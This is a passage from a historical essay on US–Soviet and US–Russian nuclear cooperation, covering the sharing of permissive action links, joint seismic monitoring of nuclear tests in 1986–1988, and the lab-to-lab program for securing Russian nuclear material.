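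Witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union adopted permissive action links (PALs). Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, dates the first approach to Moscow to 1971 and says that the Soviets weren't interested. He says they never had PALs and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped plan the Cuban deployment, implied that his side did at some point have technical controls of some kind. The best evidence for Gribkov's account is that in 1991 Ukraine had thousands of nuclear weapons on its soil that it could not use, because Moscow controlled the electronic locks and the command system.

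So locks of some sort probably existed by 1991, but the Soviet Union could have installed them at any time in the nearly thirty years before that. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to do so, because the Communist Party had always worried about disloyal generals. They might also have invented a coded switch without American help, since the idea isn't obscure.

The American record is also a reason to be cautious about any claim that the Soviet Union adopted the locks quickly. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, the defense secretary discovered that many of the smaller American weapons still had no PAL. In 1981 about half of those in Europe had only mechanical combination locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the unlocking code for America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. The Air Force has replied that nobody ever used such a code to enable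 a missile, which does not fully deny Blair's claim. The United States invented the lock and was still slow and casual about using it, so a speech in Michigan probably did not change Soviet practice within a year or two.

### Ding's theory

In 2024, Jeffrey Ding offered an explanation of why the United States shared this device with its main enemy and later refused similar ones to less dangerous states. His explanation focuses on the technology and on how much the two sides' engineers have already worked together, rather than on whether the two governments are friends or rivals.

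He starts with simple devices. A competent weapons engineer who hears that the Americans have put a coded switch in the arming circuit can design one himself. The idea is most of what he needs, and a newspaper can publish it. The giver reveals little about its weapons and the receiver reveals nothing, so the two sides need hardly any trust in each other.

American engineers made the locks, called permissive action links (PALs), more complex after 1961. They worked out how to make a weapon disable itself if someone tampered with its PAL, and had shown by 1964 that the approach would work. They wrapped later weapons, or the PALs inside them, in a protective skin that ruins the weapon if pierced. Newer PALs accept several codes, including some for training and some for disabling the weapon, and the most advanced use cryptography. To add a system this complex to an existing bomb, an engineer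 has to know which circuits matter, how the parts fit together and how the weapon behaves when something goes wrong.

Much of this knowledge is tacit, so the two sides' engineers would have to work together, which both governments fear. The giver's engineers may reveal how their own warheads are built, or how someone might defeat their locks. The receiver's engineers must describe their weapons to people who may one day want to destroy them, then rely on hardware or advice they can't fully check.

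Ding argues that only long technical cooperation overcomes this fear. Engineers who have worked together for years know what they can discuss safely and can judge whether the other side is honest. Their governments learn from experience that contact need not lead to leaks. Goodwill between leaders can't replace this cooperation, because leaders can't tell whether a circuit has been designed to deceive them.

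Crossing complexity with cooperation gives four combinations, into which his main cases fall as follows.

| | Little earlier technical cooperation | Long technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic technology** | Soviet Union, 1961–1963: the United States shared it | None of the four cases; sharing should be easy |
| **Complex technology** | China, 1990s: the United States refused. Pakistan, 1998–2003: the United States refused, but gave basic aid | Russia, from 1994: the United States shared it |

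In the Russian case, U.S. and Russian weapons laboratories worked on keeping warheads safe under an agreement called the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. The Chinese case began when China asked for help with PALs and the Clinton administration refused.

RAND agrees with Ding that a lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, but in arguing for early meetings it also credits earlier engagement for the success in the Soviet Union. Ding's reading fits the facts of 1961–1963 better. Pugwash, then six years old, gave the Americans one of their channels, but they also used newspaper articles and a public speech, which didn't require the two sides to know each other. RAND's point holds for the Russian work of the 1990s, which did require people who knew each other.

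### Pakistan, 1998–2003

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, weeks after India did. The United States responded with sanctions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and feared that extremists, or officers who sympathized with them, might get hold of a Pakistani bomb. Many American nuclear specialists considered Pakistan's arsenal the most vulnerable in the world to terrorists.

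The case for sharing looks easy, because both governments wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands and the United States had locks to offer. Agnew, who had gone on to direct Los Alamos, said the most important thing was to prevent unauthorized use, whether the weapons belonged to India, Pakistan, China or Iran.

The United States did secretly help Pakistan protect the places where it kept its nuclear weapons and materials. Between 2001 and 2007, when the program became public, Washington spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training for Pakistani guards. Americans could teach guards to use night-vision goggles without learning anything about the weapons themselves.

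American officials debated sharing PALs with Pakistan and decided that the law did not allow it. The Pakistanis also hesitated, because they suspected that an American lock would contain a hidden "kill switch" that Washington could use to disable their weapons in a crisis, perhaps during a war with India. Their suspicion was reasonable, because some American PALs do accept a code that disables the weapon, and a Pakistani engineer who had never worked with the designers had no good way to prove that a given device did not also accept a secret one.

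American military officials have since said they believe Pakistan developed its own version of the lock. If it did, a state with little American technical help got roughly what Washington had refused to give it. Nobody outside Pakistan can say publicly whether these locks resemble the simple switches of 1961 or the tamper-proof systems of the 1980s. Simple switches would fit Ding's theory well, but tamper-proof systems would suggest that a determined state can do without the long apprenticeship.

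### How much four cases can show

Ding chose the cases himself, and the United States is the country offering help in all of them, so they don't show how a Chinese or Russian government would decide whether to help a rival. The Soviet case is also the only main one involving basic technology, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the device's simplicity from everything else that was different about the early 1960s. If success means that Moscow installed locks because Americans told it about them, it is unknown whether the case was a success. It is safe to say only that the United States was willing to share, which is about half of what a theory of technology transfer should explain.

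The law could also explain the split between basic and complex aid to Pakistan. American statutes restrict what officials may tell foreigners about weapon design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other states make nuclear weapons. These rules allow aid such as helicopters but forbid aid with warhead electronics. Ding's theory predicts the same split, so the split can't show which explanation is right.

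The French case is more useful here. In the early 1970s American scientists wanted to help the French with PALs but could not legally hand over designs. Instead, the French described what they were doing and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track, an arrangement known as "negative guidance". Officials who wanted to share evidently found a way to help despite the legal limits. But France was an ally, so the episode may show only that governments bend rules for allies. The treaty also does not explain why Washington helped Russia but refused China, since it recognizes both as nuclear-weapon states.

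Domestic politics explains some of what the law does not. A president who gave weapon technology to Pakistan soon after punishing it for nuclear tests would have had trouble defending that in Congress, while Russia in the 1990s was a former enemy whose collapse caused wide alarm. But neither the law nor American politics explains Pakistan's fear of a kill switch. Ding's theory predicts this fear in a receiver that has not worked with the giver. It is the best single piece of evidence for his theory in the Pakistani case, though one suspicion in one country is limited support.

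It is also hard to tell whether the earlier cooperation caused the Russian program to succeed. Governments let their weapons engineers work together for years only when relations are already fairly good, so the political change that permitted the cooperation may have been enough to permit the sharing as well. A useful test would be a case in which two states' engineers had cooperated for a long time and their leaders then fell out.

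It is also uncertain how much a modern PAL would reveal. The details are secret, and little in the open literature shows that the lock itself gives away the warhead's design. The protective skin may be more sensitive, because knowing how it works would help someone defeat it. Ding's argument depends only on officials having feared exposure, which they plainly did. But if the fear was exaggerated, an independent technical review might have eased it much faster than a decade of joint work.

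### Does a lock invite more risk?

According to RAND, some American officials opposed giving Pakistan PALs because they feared that a government with better control over its weapons would keep them at higher readiness, raising the overall danger. Pakistan reportedly stored its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft, which is slow and inconvenient in a war but a very good safeguard against a rogue officer. With reliable locks, Pakistani generals might have felt able to stop storing them separately.

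As an invented example, suppose a lock cuts each ready weapon's chance of unauthorized use by 90 percent, and the owner responds by keeping three times as many weapons ready. The risk of unauthorized use still falls, to three-tenths of what it was. But a lock doesn't prevent a crash on the road or a valid order that a leader gives because of a false alarm. If those other dangers made up half of the original risk and tripled along with the number of ready weapons, the total risk would rise by 65 percent.

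The armed services found PALs attractive because the locks would let them disperse weapons more widely, which gives the objection some support. But the aircraft that Agnew saw in 1960 was on alert, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, before PALs existed. NATO kept it ready because it feared a Soviet attack. A state that is frightened enough will ready its weapons with or without locks, and withholding the locks then only removes a safeguard.

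The reply is stronger for a state that already keeps weapons on alert, as the Soviet Union did, than for Pakistan, which stored its warheads apart from its missiles. That arrangement made the weapons slower to use and was still worth preserving. But refusal carried a risk even in Pakistan's case, because in a serious crisis with India it would probably have put its warheads and missiles together anyway, when it was too late to start fitting complex locks.

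## Joint monitoring of nuclear tests, 1986–1988

Americans could tell others about a lock without leaving home, but monitoring a rival's underground nuclear tests is harder because the most useful instruments are close to the explosion. In 1986 a private American group placed instruments near the main Soviet test site, 24 years after scientists at a Pugwash conference recommended something similar.

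By then the two governments were arguing about the size of tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they would respect the limit, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, and the Reagan administration said several Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet testing in July 1985 and urged the United States to do the same. Reagan refused, and his officials argued that nobody could reliably check whether the Soviet Union was obeying a total ban.

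### A private agreement

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group founded by lawyers in 1970, did no seismology. But at a Moscow workshop on 22 May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist on its staff, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around the main Soviet and American test sites, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and in Nevada. Six days later, Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind.

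Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) says that Velikhov already had his government's approval for the basic idea. The Central Committee of the Communist Party formally endorsed the project only on 9 July (CPSU CC 1986), five days after the American seismologists landed in Moscow and on the day they set up their first station. Velikhov had evidently gone ahead on an informal promise, which was a considerable risk for a Soviet official.

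The committee acted on a memorandum from six senior men, including the foreign minister, the defense minister and the head of the ministry that built nuclear weapons. *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history of the project, reports that the defense and nuclear ministries opposed monitoring agreements with the United States at the time. Their ministers probably signed the memorandum because Gorbachev had staked his reputation on the test moratorium. The committee also ordered publicity, including an interview with Velikhov in Pravda and a television report from one of the stations.

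The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) raised about $1 million in three weeks from foundations and individuals, and expected the first year to cost $2.4 million. It recruited Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado to direct the research, and Jonathan Berger and James Brune to lead the field teams. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography lent most of the first instruments. Although the project was private, it needed Washington's permission to export the equipment, and received it in little more than a week. In its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the NRDC said that it had received quiet help from inside the executive branch and was willing to hand the project over to the government. Meanwhile, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, was publicly criticizing the project.

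### Estimating a yield from a distance

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, and a seismometer records how much the ground moves when they arrive. Seismologists correct that movement for distance and take its logarithm, which gives a magnitude like that of an earthquake. They convert the magnitude to a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. American seismologists knew the yields of American tests, so their formula reflected the properties of the rock under Nevada.

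The same bomb produces a larger seismic signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada because the rock under the two test sites differs. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress by its own technical advisers, explains that the rock deep under the Nevada site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and lets more of the energy through.

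Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. For that magnitude, the formula gives a yield of 10^2.80, or about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit. To allow for the Kazakh rock, seismologists subtract a correction from the magnitude before using the formula. Because magnitudes are logarithmic, a small correction changes the estimated yield a great deal.

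| Correction | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20, the US government's choice in 1977 | 6.00 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's value for Semipalatinsk | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

Much of the case for Soviet cheating therefore depended on a quarter of a magnitude unit. Each side accused the other of choosing the number for political reasons. Evernden and Marsh say the government picked a correction that was too small and never explained why. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, objects to any correction and says the Carter administration adopted it to avoid confronting Moscow.

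Even 173 kilotons is over the limit, but Evernden and Marsh reply that a slightly larger correction, or small errors in the formula, could account for the excess. The Office of Technology Assessment cites another calculation that also used waves that travel along the earth's surface, which are less sensitive to hot rock below. That calculation put the average yield of the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 at about 150 kilotons. The office also found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed the limit, and that roughly as many American tests did when seismologists measured them the same way. It concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

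Local measurements could narrow the uncertainty. One method was to explode a device of known yield at the Soviet site and measure the magnitude. Cochran described another that didn't need a Soviet explosion, which was to record a Nevada test at a station near Semipalatinsk. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, and a wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it would in the other direction, so the recording could help determine the correction.

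A total ban raised a different problem, because a country that cheated would test a small device, and might set it off in a large underground cavity. That can make the low-frequency seismic signal normally used for detection 70 times weaker. A cavity weakens high-frequency signals much less, perhaps by a factor of ten, but they fade with distance, so detecting them would probably require stations inside the country.

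### Restrictions on both sides

The American team set up three stations around the Soviet test site by the end of August 1986, each about 200 kilometers away. They began with portable instruments on the surface and later added more sensitive ones in holes up to 100 meters deep, where there is less background vibration. Soviet seismologists worked with them at each station, but the Americans could not enter the test site.

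The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, and the military insisted that the stations not record its tests. An officer flew to each station a few days before an explosion to see the instruments shut down and sealed, and had to make another visit before they could restart. Travel took so long that in the first weeks the stations were off about half the time. Cochran argued that this did little harm, since the project was meant to show that stations could detect secret tests, and the shutdowns gave the NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests, which no American had received before. But the rule kept the Americans from measuring the explosions their government was complaining about.

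The US government was stricter about admitting people. In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose sites in the United States. The administration held up their visas until after their planned departure, then said they could visit the proposed sites only if they first went to the Nevada Test Site to watch a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American method of measuring yield. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), officials objected that the visitors did not represent the Soviet government.

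CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and monitors calculate the yield from the speed of the crushing. The administration wanted to use CORRTEX on every large Soviet test. Moscow didn't want to renegotiate a treaty that both states had signed, and doubted that a foreign team could learn enough about the rock to trust its own readings. CORRTEX also couldn't detect secret tests, because the host country has to invite the monitors to install the cable. Moscow therefore refused to let the seismologists attend. They spent their seven days in La Jolla, California, choosing the sites from maps, slides and rock samples.

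Cochran complained that American scientists had more freedom to work in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues had in the United States. By 1988 three monitoring stations were operating around the Nevada test site, and a Soviet team had brought its own digital recorder to the one at Deep Springs, California, so Washington must have relaxed its rule on Soviet scientists by then.

### What the stations recorded

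The stations picked up mining blasts, distant earthquakes and background noise. In 1987 the Soviet side set off three chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons as a trial, and the instruments recorded them clearly from 200 to 650 kilometers away. A 10-ton explosion is 1/15,000 of the treaty limit. Before one of the planned explosions the recorder began to move two minutes early, and many of those present thought that someone had fired too soon. Amramina and Pilipenko relate that Holly Eissler, a seismologist from San Diego, recognized the trace at once as a distant earthquake. Sceptics had doubted that seismologists could tell earthquakes from explosions.

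The Office of Technology Assessment found the recordings "very impressive" but reported that seismologists still disagreed about how well such results would apply to the rest of the country. Most experts thought that a good seismic network inside the Soviet Union, combined with strict rules on cavities and industrial blasts, could verify a limit of about 5 kilotons. Nobody had shown that a limit below 1 or 2 kilotons could be verified.

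The project was valuable mostly because it made known facts hard to deny. Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that they had learned little new. Specialists on both sides already knew about the difference between the two sites. The Soviet public did not know about it, because censors cut articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, including articles that defended the Soviet Union.

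### The governments' own experiment

At the Washington summit of December 1987, the two governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The White House said the experiment was meant to help them agree on how to verify the 1974 treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). It let the United States demonstrate CORRTEX, as it had wanted, and let the Soviet Union compare the result with seismic measurements.

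This experiment involved the people who designed and tested the bombs. By June 1988, 34 American technicians were preparing at Semipalatinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*, and six Soviet scientists had been at the Nevada site for three earlier American tests. Troy Wade, an American official who helped negotiate the experiment, recalls in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that the Soviet visitors' presence caused tension at the Nevada site.

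The Nevada explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet one followed in September. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, sat in the control room with seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists. Discover's *Testing nuclear weapons is more important than ever* describes his fear that the bomb would fizzle in front of them and make the American deterrent look weak. The Nevada test cost $25 million, about ten times the NRDC's budget for its first year.

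The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits the experiment with making agreement on verification possible. In June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that allowed on-site measurements and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country. The treaty came into force that year. Amramina and Pilipenko say that both sides' analysis of the new measurements showed that the Soviet Union had never broken the limit at Semipalatinsk.

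In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, calls the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists the main result, ahead of any monitoring procedure. This is a participant's view, on a website that celebrates the cooperation. It still carries some weight, because Mikhailov became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992 and the laboratories' work together in the 1990s grew out of these contacts.

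### What the private project changed

The case for the NRDC's influence is strongest on Soviet access. We know who proposed the stations, who took the idea to the Soviet leadership and when the leadership agreed, and the equipment was installed. By late 1988 the network had moved to four new locations, and American universities were negotiating for 20 stations. Gorbachev had already promised that verification would be no obstacle, so the NRDC did not change his mind, but it gave him a way to prove he meant it when the US government would not negotiate a ban. The missile treaty of December 1987 also widened access by admitting American inspectors.

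The effect on Congress is more doubtful. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. The NRDC said the project had led to the vote by persuading important moderates that Soviet attitudes had changed. This is the NRDC's own account, and Gorbachev's year-old moratorium could have persuaded the same people. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure before it became law. Two years later, Cochran guessed that Moscow had given up on Congress and decided to deal with Reagan.

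In a 1988 debate with Cochran in *Nuclear Testing*, Robert Barker, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, said the United States had to keep testing for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons. He argued that new missiles and bombers put different stresses on their warheads, and that designers needed tests to add modern safety and security features. Cochran answered that existing weapons were reliable enough and that the administration really wanted new ones. Neither argument depended on how well seismometers could detect tests, so better seismology would not have won the administration over. The project had weakened one objection to a test ban, but officials like Barker had another, and the treaty that came into force in 1990 still allowed both states to test up to 150 kilotons.

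## The US–Russian nuclear laboratory program

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Americans began to worry more about who was guarding the plutonium than about the size of Russian test explosions. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, or Minatom, had about a million employees and could no longer pay them regularly. *Russian-American Collaboration* (Younger 1993) reported that this included even senior weapons researchers, and that their salaries lost most of their value to inflation. Everyone was growing food, and the first signs of malnutrition had appeared in the closed cities around the weapons laboratories.

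*Striking a Balance*, Talmadge's study of the program (Nonproliferation Review, 2005), reports that the two laboratories that designed Soviet warheads, Arzamas-16 (now Sarov) and Chelyabinsk-70 (now Snezhinsk), each held more than a tonne of plutonium and more than a tonne of highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms of plutonium. Nobody knew exactly how much material the nuclear complex held. In *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a discussion among Siegfried Hecker, Stephen Younger, John Shaner and other Los Alamos staff, Ronald Augustson recalls learning that the Russians kept an enormous system of paper records that nobody checked. Soviet managers had cared about output, so when a process yielded more plutonium than the plan required, they put the surplus aside for a bad month and sometimes forgot where they had put it.

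Soviet nuclear security had depended on closed borders, disciplined guards and fear, all of which were weakening. At the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian research center in Moscow, one building that held highly enriched uranium had a decrepit chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman.

### Starting with physics

Some American and Soviet weapons scientists already knew each other from the joint tests of 1988. The Soviet side had been proposing joint research ever since, but the Americans had hesitated, partly because they suspected an intelligence operation. On 16 December 1991 the US energy secretary, James Watkins, asked his laboratory directors how to keep Russian weapons scientists from leaving for countries such as Iran and Iraq. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos, replied that the Russian directors would have plenty of ideas and suggested going to ask them. In February 1992 the directors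 of the two Russian laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, came to the United States, and Hecker and his colleague from Livermore, the other American design laboratory, visited theirs.

The scientists listed possible joint projects, ranging from basic physics to nuclear materials control and weapons safety. Watkins approved the physics projects almost at once, but the rest had to go through several government departments.

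They chose explosive generators that produce extremely strong magnetic fields. Such a generator sets up a field inside a metal conductor, then crushes the conductor with explosives, which squeezes the field into a smaller space and makes it far stronger. Alexander Pavlovskii at Arzamas-16 and Max Fowler at Los Alamos had followed each other's work since 1965 and first met in 1982. In the early 1980s Los Alamos had spent almost $300,000 copying one of Pavlovskii's generators, and he later asked why the Americans hadn't ordered it from him.

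The Energy Department gave permission but no money, so Hecker used discretionary research funds. People in Washington feared that the money would support weapons work or the Communist Party, so Younger and Shaner wrote contracts that paid only for finished work. Los Alamos would pay $100,000 for the test of a large generator at Arzamas-16 and another $100,000 for five smaller ones that the Russians would bring to New Mexico. The lab did not ask how the institute spent the money afterwards, which saved both sides a lot of auditing.

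The two laboratories signed the contracts in October 1992, but the first payment was slow to arrive. In August 1993 the director of Arzamas-16, Vladimir Belugin, told Younger that his people couldn't buy medical supplies for their children and that without American help they would have to do something else. A US senator later repeated the complaint in Congress as "You're driving us into the hands of the Chinese". The first experiment took place at Arzamas-16 in September. In October eight Russians came to Los Alamos, where the joint team measured the magnetic field strength at which a high-temperature superconductor stops superconducting.

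The results were publishable physics, but the contracts mattered more for later cooperation because each side had seen the other honor an agreement. In January 1994 the laboratories signed an umbrella contract worth up to $2 million. It settled the legal terms in advance, so a new project might need only two pages of paperwork.

### The slower official program

The US government was meanwhile running a much larger effort. In November 1991 Congress had set aside $400 million of the defense budget to address the dangers left by the Soviet arsenal, in a program named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The money helped destroy missiles and their silos, and supplied rail cars, armored blankets and containers for bringing warheads back to Russia from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

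It achieved much less on material protection, control and accounting, for which it had only about $10 million. Three American departments had to agree on every position before diplomats could present it, so the two governments had about one serious exchange every few months. The Russians suspected American motives and would not officially admit that they had trouble controlling their material. After nearly two years, in September 1993, the governments agreed to improve security on one production line at a fuel factory in Elektrostal, near Moscow. The uranium on that line was too weakly enriched for a bomb. The same factory held thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the agreement did not cover.

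The laboratory scientists tend to blame the deadlock on American red tape, but Joseph Pilat, a policy specialist at Los Alamos, reminded his colleagues at the round table that Russian officials had been at least as responsible.

### One upgrade, from first meeting to inspection

The upgrade at Arzamas-16 shows how the lab-to-lab method worked.

1. *First contact.* In August 1992 Augustson and his colleague Mark Mullen met three specialists from Arzamas-16 at a Nunn–Lugar meeting in Omaha about a proposed store for material from dismantled warheads. The store made little progress, but the men kept talking. At a seminar in St. Petersburg that October, Mullen drew a computerized accounting system on a paper napkin for Sergei Zykov, who understood it quickly.

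2. *Permission.* In April 1994 Hecker met Charles Curtis, a new under secretary of energy, the day after members of Congress had criticized Curtis over reported thefts. Hecker asked for about $2 million, and Curtis said he would find it. Younger then telephoned Radi Il'kaev at Arzamas-16, who needed Moscow's approval and got it in a single weekend.

3. *Contract.* Six weeks after that, Hecker and Belugin signed the first six contracts. On the same trip Hecker asked how Belugin knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin said it couldn't happen, because the consequences for the thief would be grave. Hecker kept asking until Belugin conceded that it was a problem. Hecker had first raised the subject more than two years earlier.

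4. *Demonstration.* The two teams planned a model system together and wrote the plan in both languages. Half of the equipment was Russian. Sensors reported to central computers, which raised an alarm if anyone made an unauthorized change. The system was running by January 1995, and in March the scientists showed it to the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet team at the 1988 test in Nevada.

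5. *Installation.* The scientists then had to put similar equipment into buildings where people handled real weapons material. The physics contracts had already established payment on delivery, and the umbrella contract covered the legal terms.

6. *Checking.* Russian law kept Americans out of the most sensitive buildings. In autumn 1995 the laboratories agreed on what they called assurances, which were substitutes for a visit. Russian officials would certify the work in writing, their institutes would report on it, and the Americans would receive photographs and videotape of the equipment in use.

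An assurance such as a videotape can show that a sensor was working on the day of filming, but not that anyone responds to the alarm a year later. Assurances were still good enough for people who expected to meet again and knew what questions to ask.

The Kurchatov Institute moved faster because it did not belong to Minatom. Williams dates the first formal contacts to summer 1994 in *US/Russian Laboratory-to-Laboratory MPC&A at the RRC Kurchatov Institute*, a summary from the Sandia laboratory. Los Alamos and Sandia hired the institute to install an accounting system and physical security around two small experimental reactors. The scientists had largely finished this model system by the end of 1994, and experts from Minatom's own sites came to see it the following February. Rose Gottemoeller, who handled Russian affairs at the White House, said that by then the Americans had stopped approaching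 Minatom, and Minatom had suddenly begun approaching them. In May 1995 Livermore added a task to measure the fuel's enrichment from the gamma rays it gives off, so that an inspector can check whether the fuel matches its label.

### Money and sites

The budget grew unusually fast for a US government program. The table combines Talmadge's figures with the split between the Defense and Energy departments given in her article's notes. Funding is listed by US fiscal year and covers both the laboratory and government tracks, except in 1994. Site counts are cumulative and listed by the calendar year in which work began.

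| Year | US funding | Sites on the laboratory track | Sites on the government track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | About $2 million for the laboratory track | 2 | 1 |
| 1995 | $41 million | 6 | 1 |
| 1996 | $99 million | 9 | 16 |
| 1997 | Almost $115 million | 9 | 17 |

By 2001 the annual figure had passed $170 million.

These counts make the government track look more significant than it was, because most of its sites were research institutes and universities with little material. One, a branch of the Khlopin Radium Institute, held only grams. Eight of the laboratory track's nine sites held more than a tonne of highly enriched uranium, and five of those eight also held more than a tonne of plutonium. The two tracks also overlapped at some sites. A map by Augustson and Phillips (1996), in *Nuclear Materials Protection, Control, and Accounting in the Russian Federation*, has a separate category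 for places where both were at work.

A site was counted once work began there, often in a single building, so the number of sites is a poor measure of how much material was well secured. Talmadge judged in 2005, after 13 years of work and more than a billion dollars in spending, that the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the vulnerable material in the former Soviet Union. At that pace, securing the rest would take another 13 years.

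The storage facility that Augustson and Mullen had worked on became a separate project at Mayak, in the Urals. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Way Forward for US-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* describes a building meant to hold 50 metric tons of plutonium from Russian weapons. It calls the project a good example of cooperation on balance, though construction had gone badly and the two sides had not agreed on how much the Americans could learn about the building's contents.

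### Discussing warheads without describing them

Working together on warheads was harder than working together on stores of metal. In May 1992 Pavlovskii gave Younger a list of possible topics, and Younger crossed out large parts of it because they were sensitive or secret. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, refused to let the laboratories work on weapon safety unless other departments supervised them.

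The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, an agreement the two governments signed in December 1994, provided that supervision. It let specialists exchange technical information on preventing accidents with warheads and keeping them out of the wrong hands. It came into force in 1995, according to a PONARS Eurasia memo on the laboratories by Alla Kassianova of Stanford University, and was one of several official sources of money for the laboratories' joint projects. One project, TOBOS, dealt with monitoring containers. This suited specialists who could not discuss designs, because a sensor on a sealed container can detect that somebody has moved or opened it without revealing what is inside.

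The two sides had already solved a similar problem together. During the test negotiations, specialists realized that the cables used to measure an explosion's yield might also pick up signals that revealed how the bomb worked. Between 1988 and 1990 they jointly designed devices to keep these signals out of the cables. Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister, spent three days in October 1990 on the details. The two sides first agreed on the one fact that the other side needed, then built equipment that would supply only that fact.

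Where no device could do this, the scientists had to rely on their own judgment. Participants from both countries told Kassianova in almost the same words that they always knew where the boundary was. People with security clearances would be unlikely to say otherwise. But weapons scientists spend their careers learning what they may not say, and they are better placed than diplomats to notice when an innocent question is leading toward secret information.

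Jeffrey Ding treats the exchange as proof that complex safety technology passes only between engineers who have worked together for a long time. But the period of joint work before the agreement seems rather short. The governments signed it six years after the joint tests and fifteen months after the first joint experiment at Arzamas-16.

Russia let the agreement expire in 2005.

### Who should be in charge?

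Hecker and Talmadge both think that the program worked best when scientists had room to act, but they explain this differently. Hecker emphasizes trust in *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a 2016 book by participants. In his account, joint science showed each side that the other was just as patriotic, which made it possible to discuss security. Younger described the same idea as working "side by side as equals". The Russians had insisted on equality from the start. Pavlovskii said at Los Alamos, during the directors' exchange of February 1992, that they were not interested in welfare.

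Talmadge focuses more on how officials and scientists divided the work. In her account, the best years were 1995 to 1997, when officials set the goals, defended the program and raised the money, while scientists chose the projects and agreed on the details with their counterparts. Laboratory staff worked inside the Energy Department in Washington, and a joint group of American and Russian scientists met regularly. The scientists on each side persuaded their own government, so the two governments rarely had to bargain directly. At the Russian institutes, the scientists also involved the security service, the FSB, while a plan was still informal, which made a later veto less likely.

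She gives an example of what could go wrong when politicians moved first. In 1995 the two governments decided that their presidents should receive a joint report on nuclear security. American officials insisted on including the laboratories' tentative plans for the four plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads. The Russian scientists had not yet won support for the plans at home, and their government removed them from the report. Recovering from the setback took about two years, and nobody finished the report.

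The officials who took control in 1997 had a reasonable case. They thought the laboratories had chosen sites and buildings almost at random. Some scientists had picked projects to build trust, though the projects did little to secure material, and some had promoted their own laboratory's products. This may be tolerable in a program that costs $3 million a year, but at $100 million, one bad audit could have turned Congress against the whole program. The department was also legally responsible for the money.

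The officials' remedy did a lot of damage, however. They merged the two tracks and pushed laboratory staff out of positions of authority. Hecker said the laboratories had gone in about two years from being the brains of the program to being its hands. In 1998 the officials wrote standard guidelines for every site without consulting anyone in Russia, then applied them to projects already under way and froze or cancelled some of those that fell short. *Building a Genuine US-Russian Partnership for Nuclear Security* criticizes the similar practice of evaluating each project with a team that had no Russian members.

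The worst dispute was about access. The new review team rejected assurances and wanted Americans to see the equipment in person. A department audit in September 1999 listed several other ways to judge whether an upgrade was working, including photographs, operating data and talks with site staff. It also concluded that without access the department could be less sure that upgrades were justified, properly installed and used. Officials accepted that conclusion but ignored the alternatives, and told Russia that they would sign no new contracts at the two design laboratories or the four warhead plants unless Americans were allowed in.

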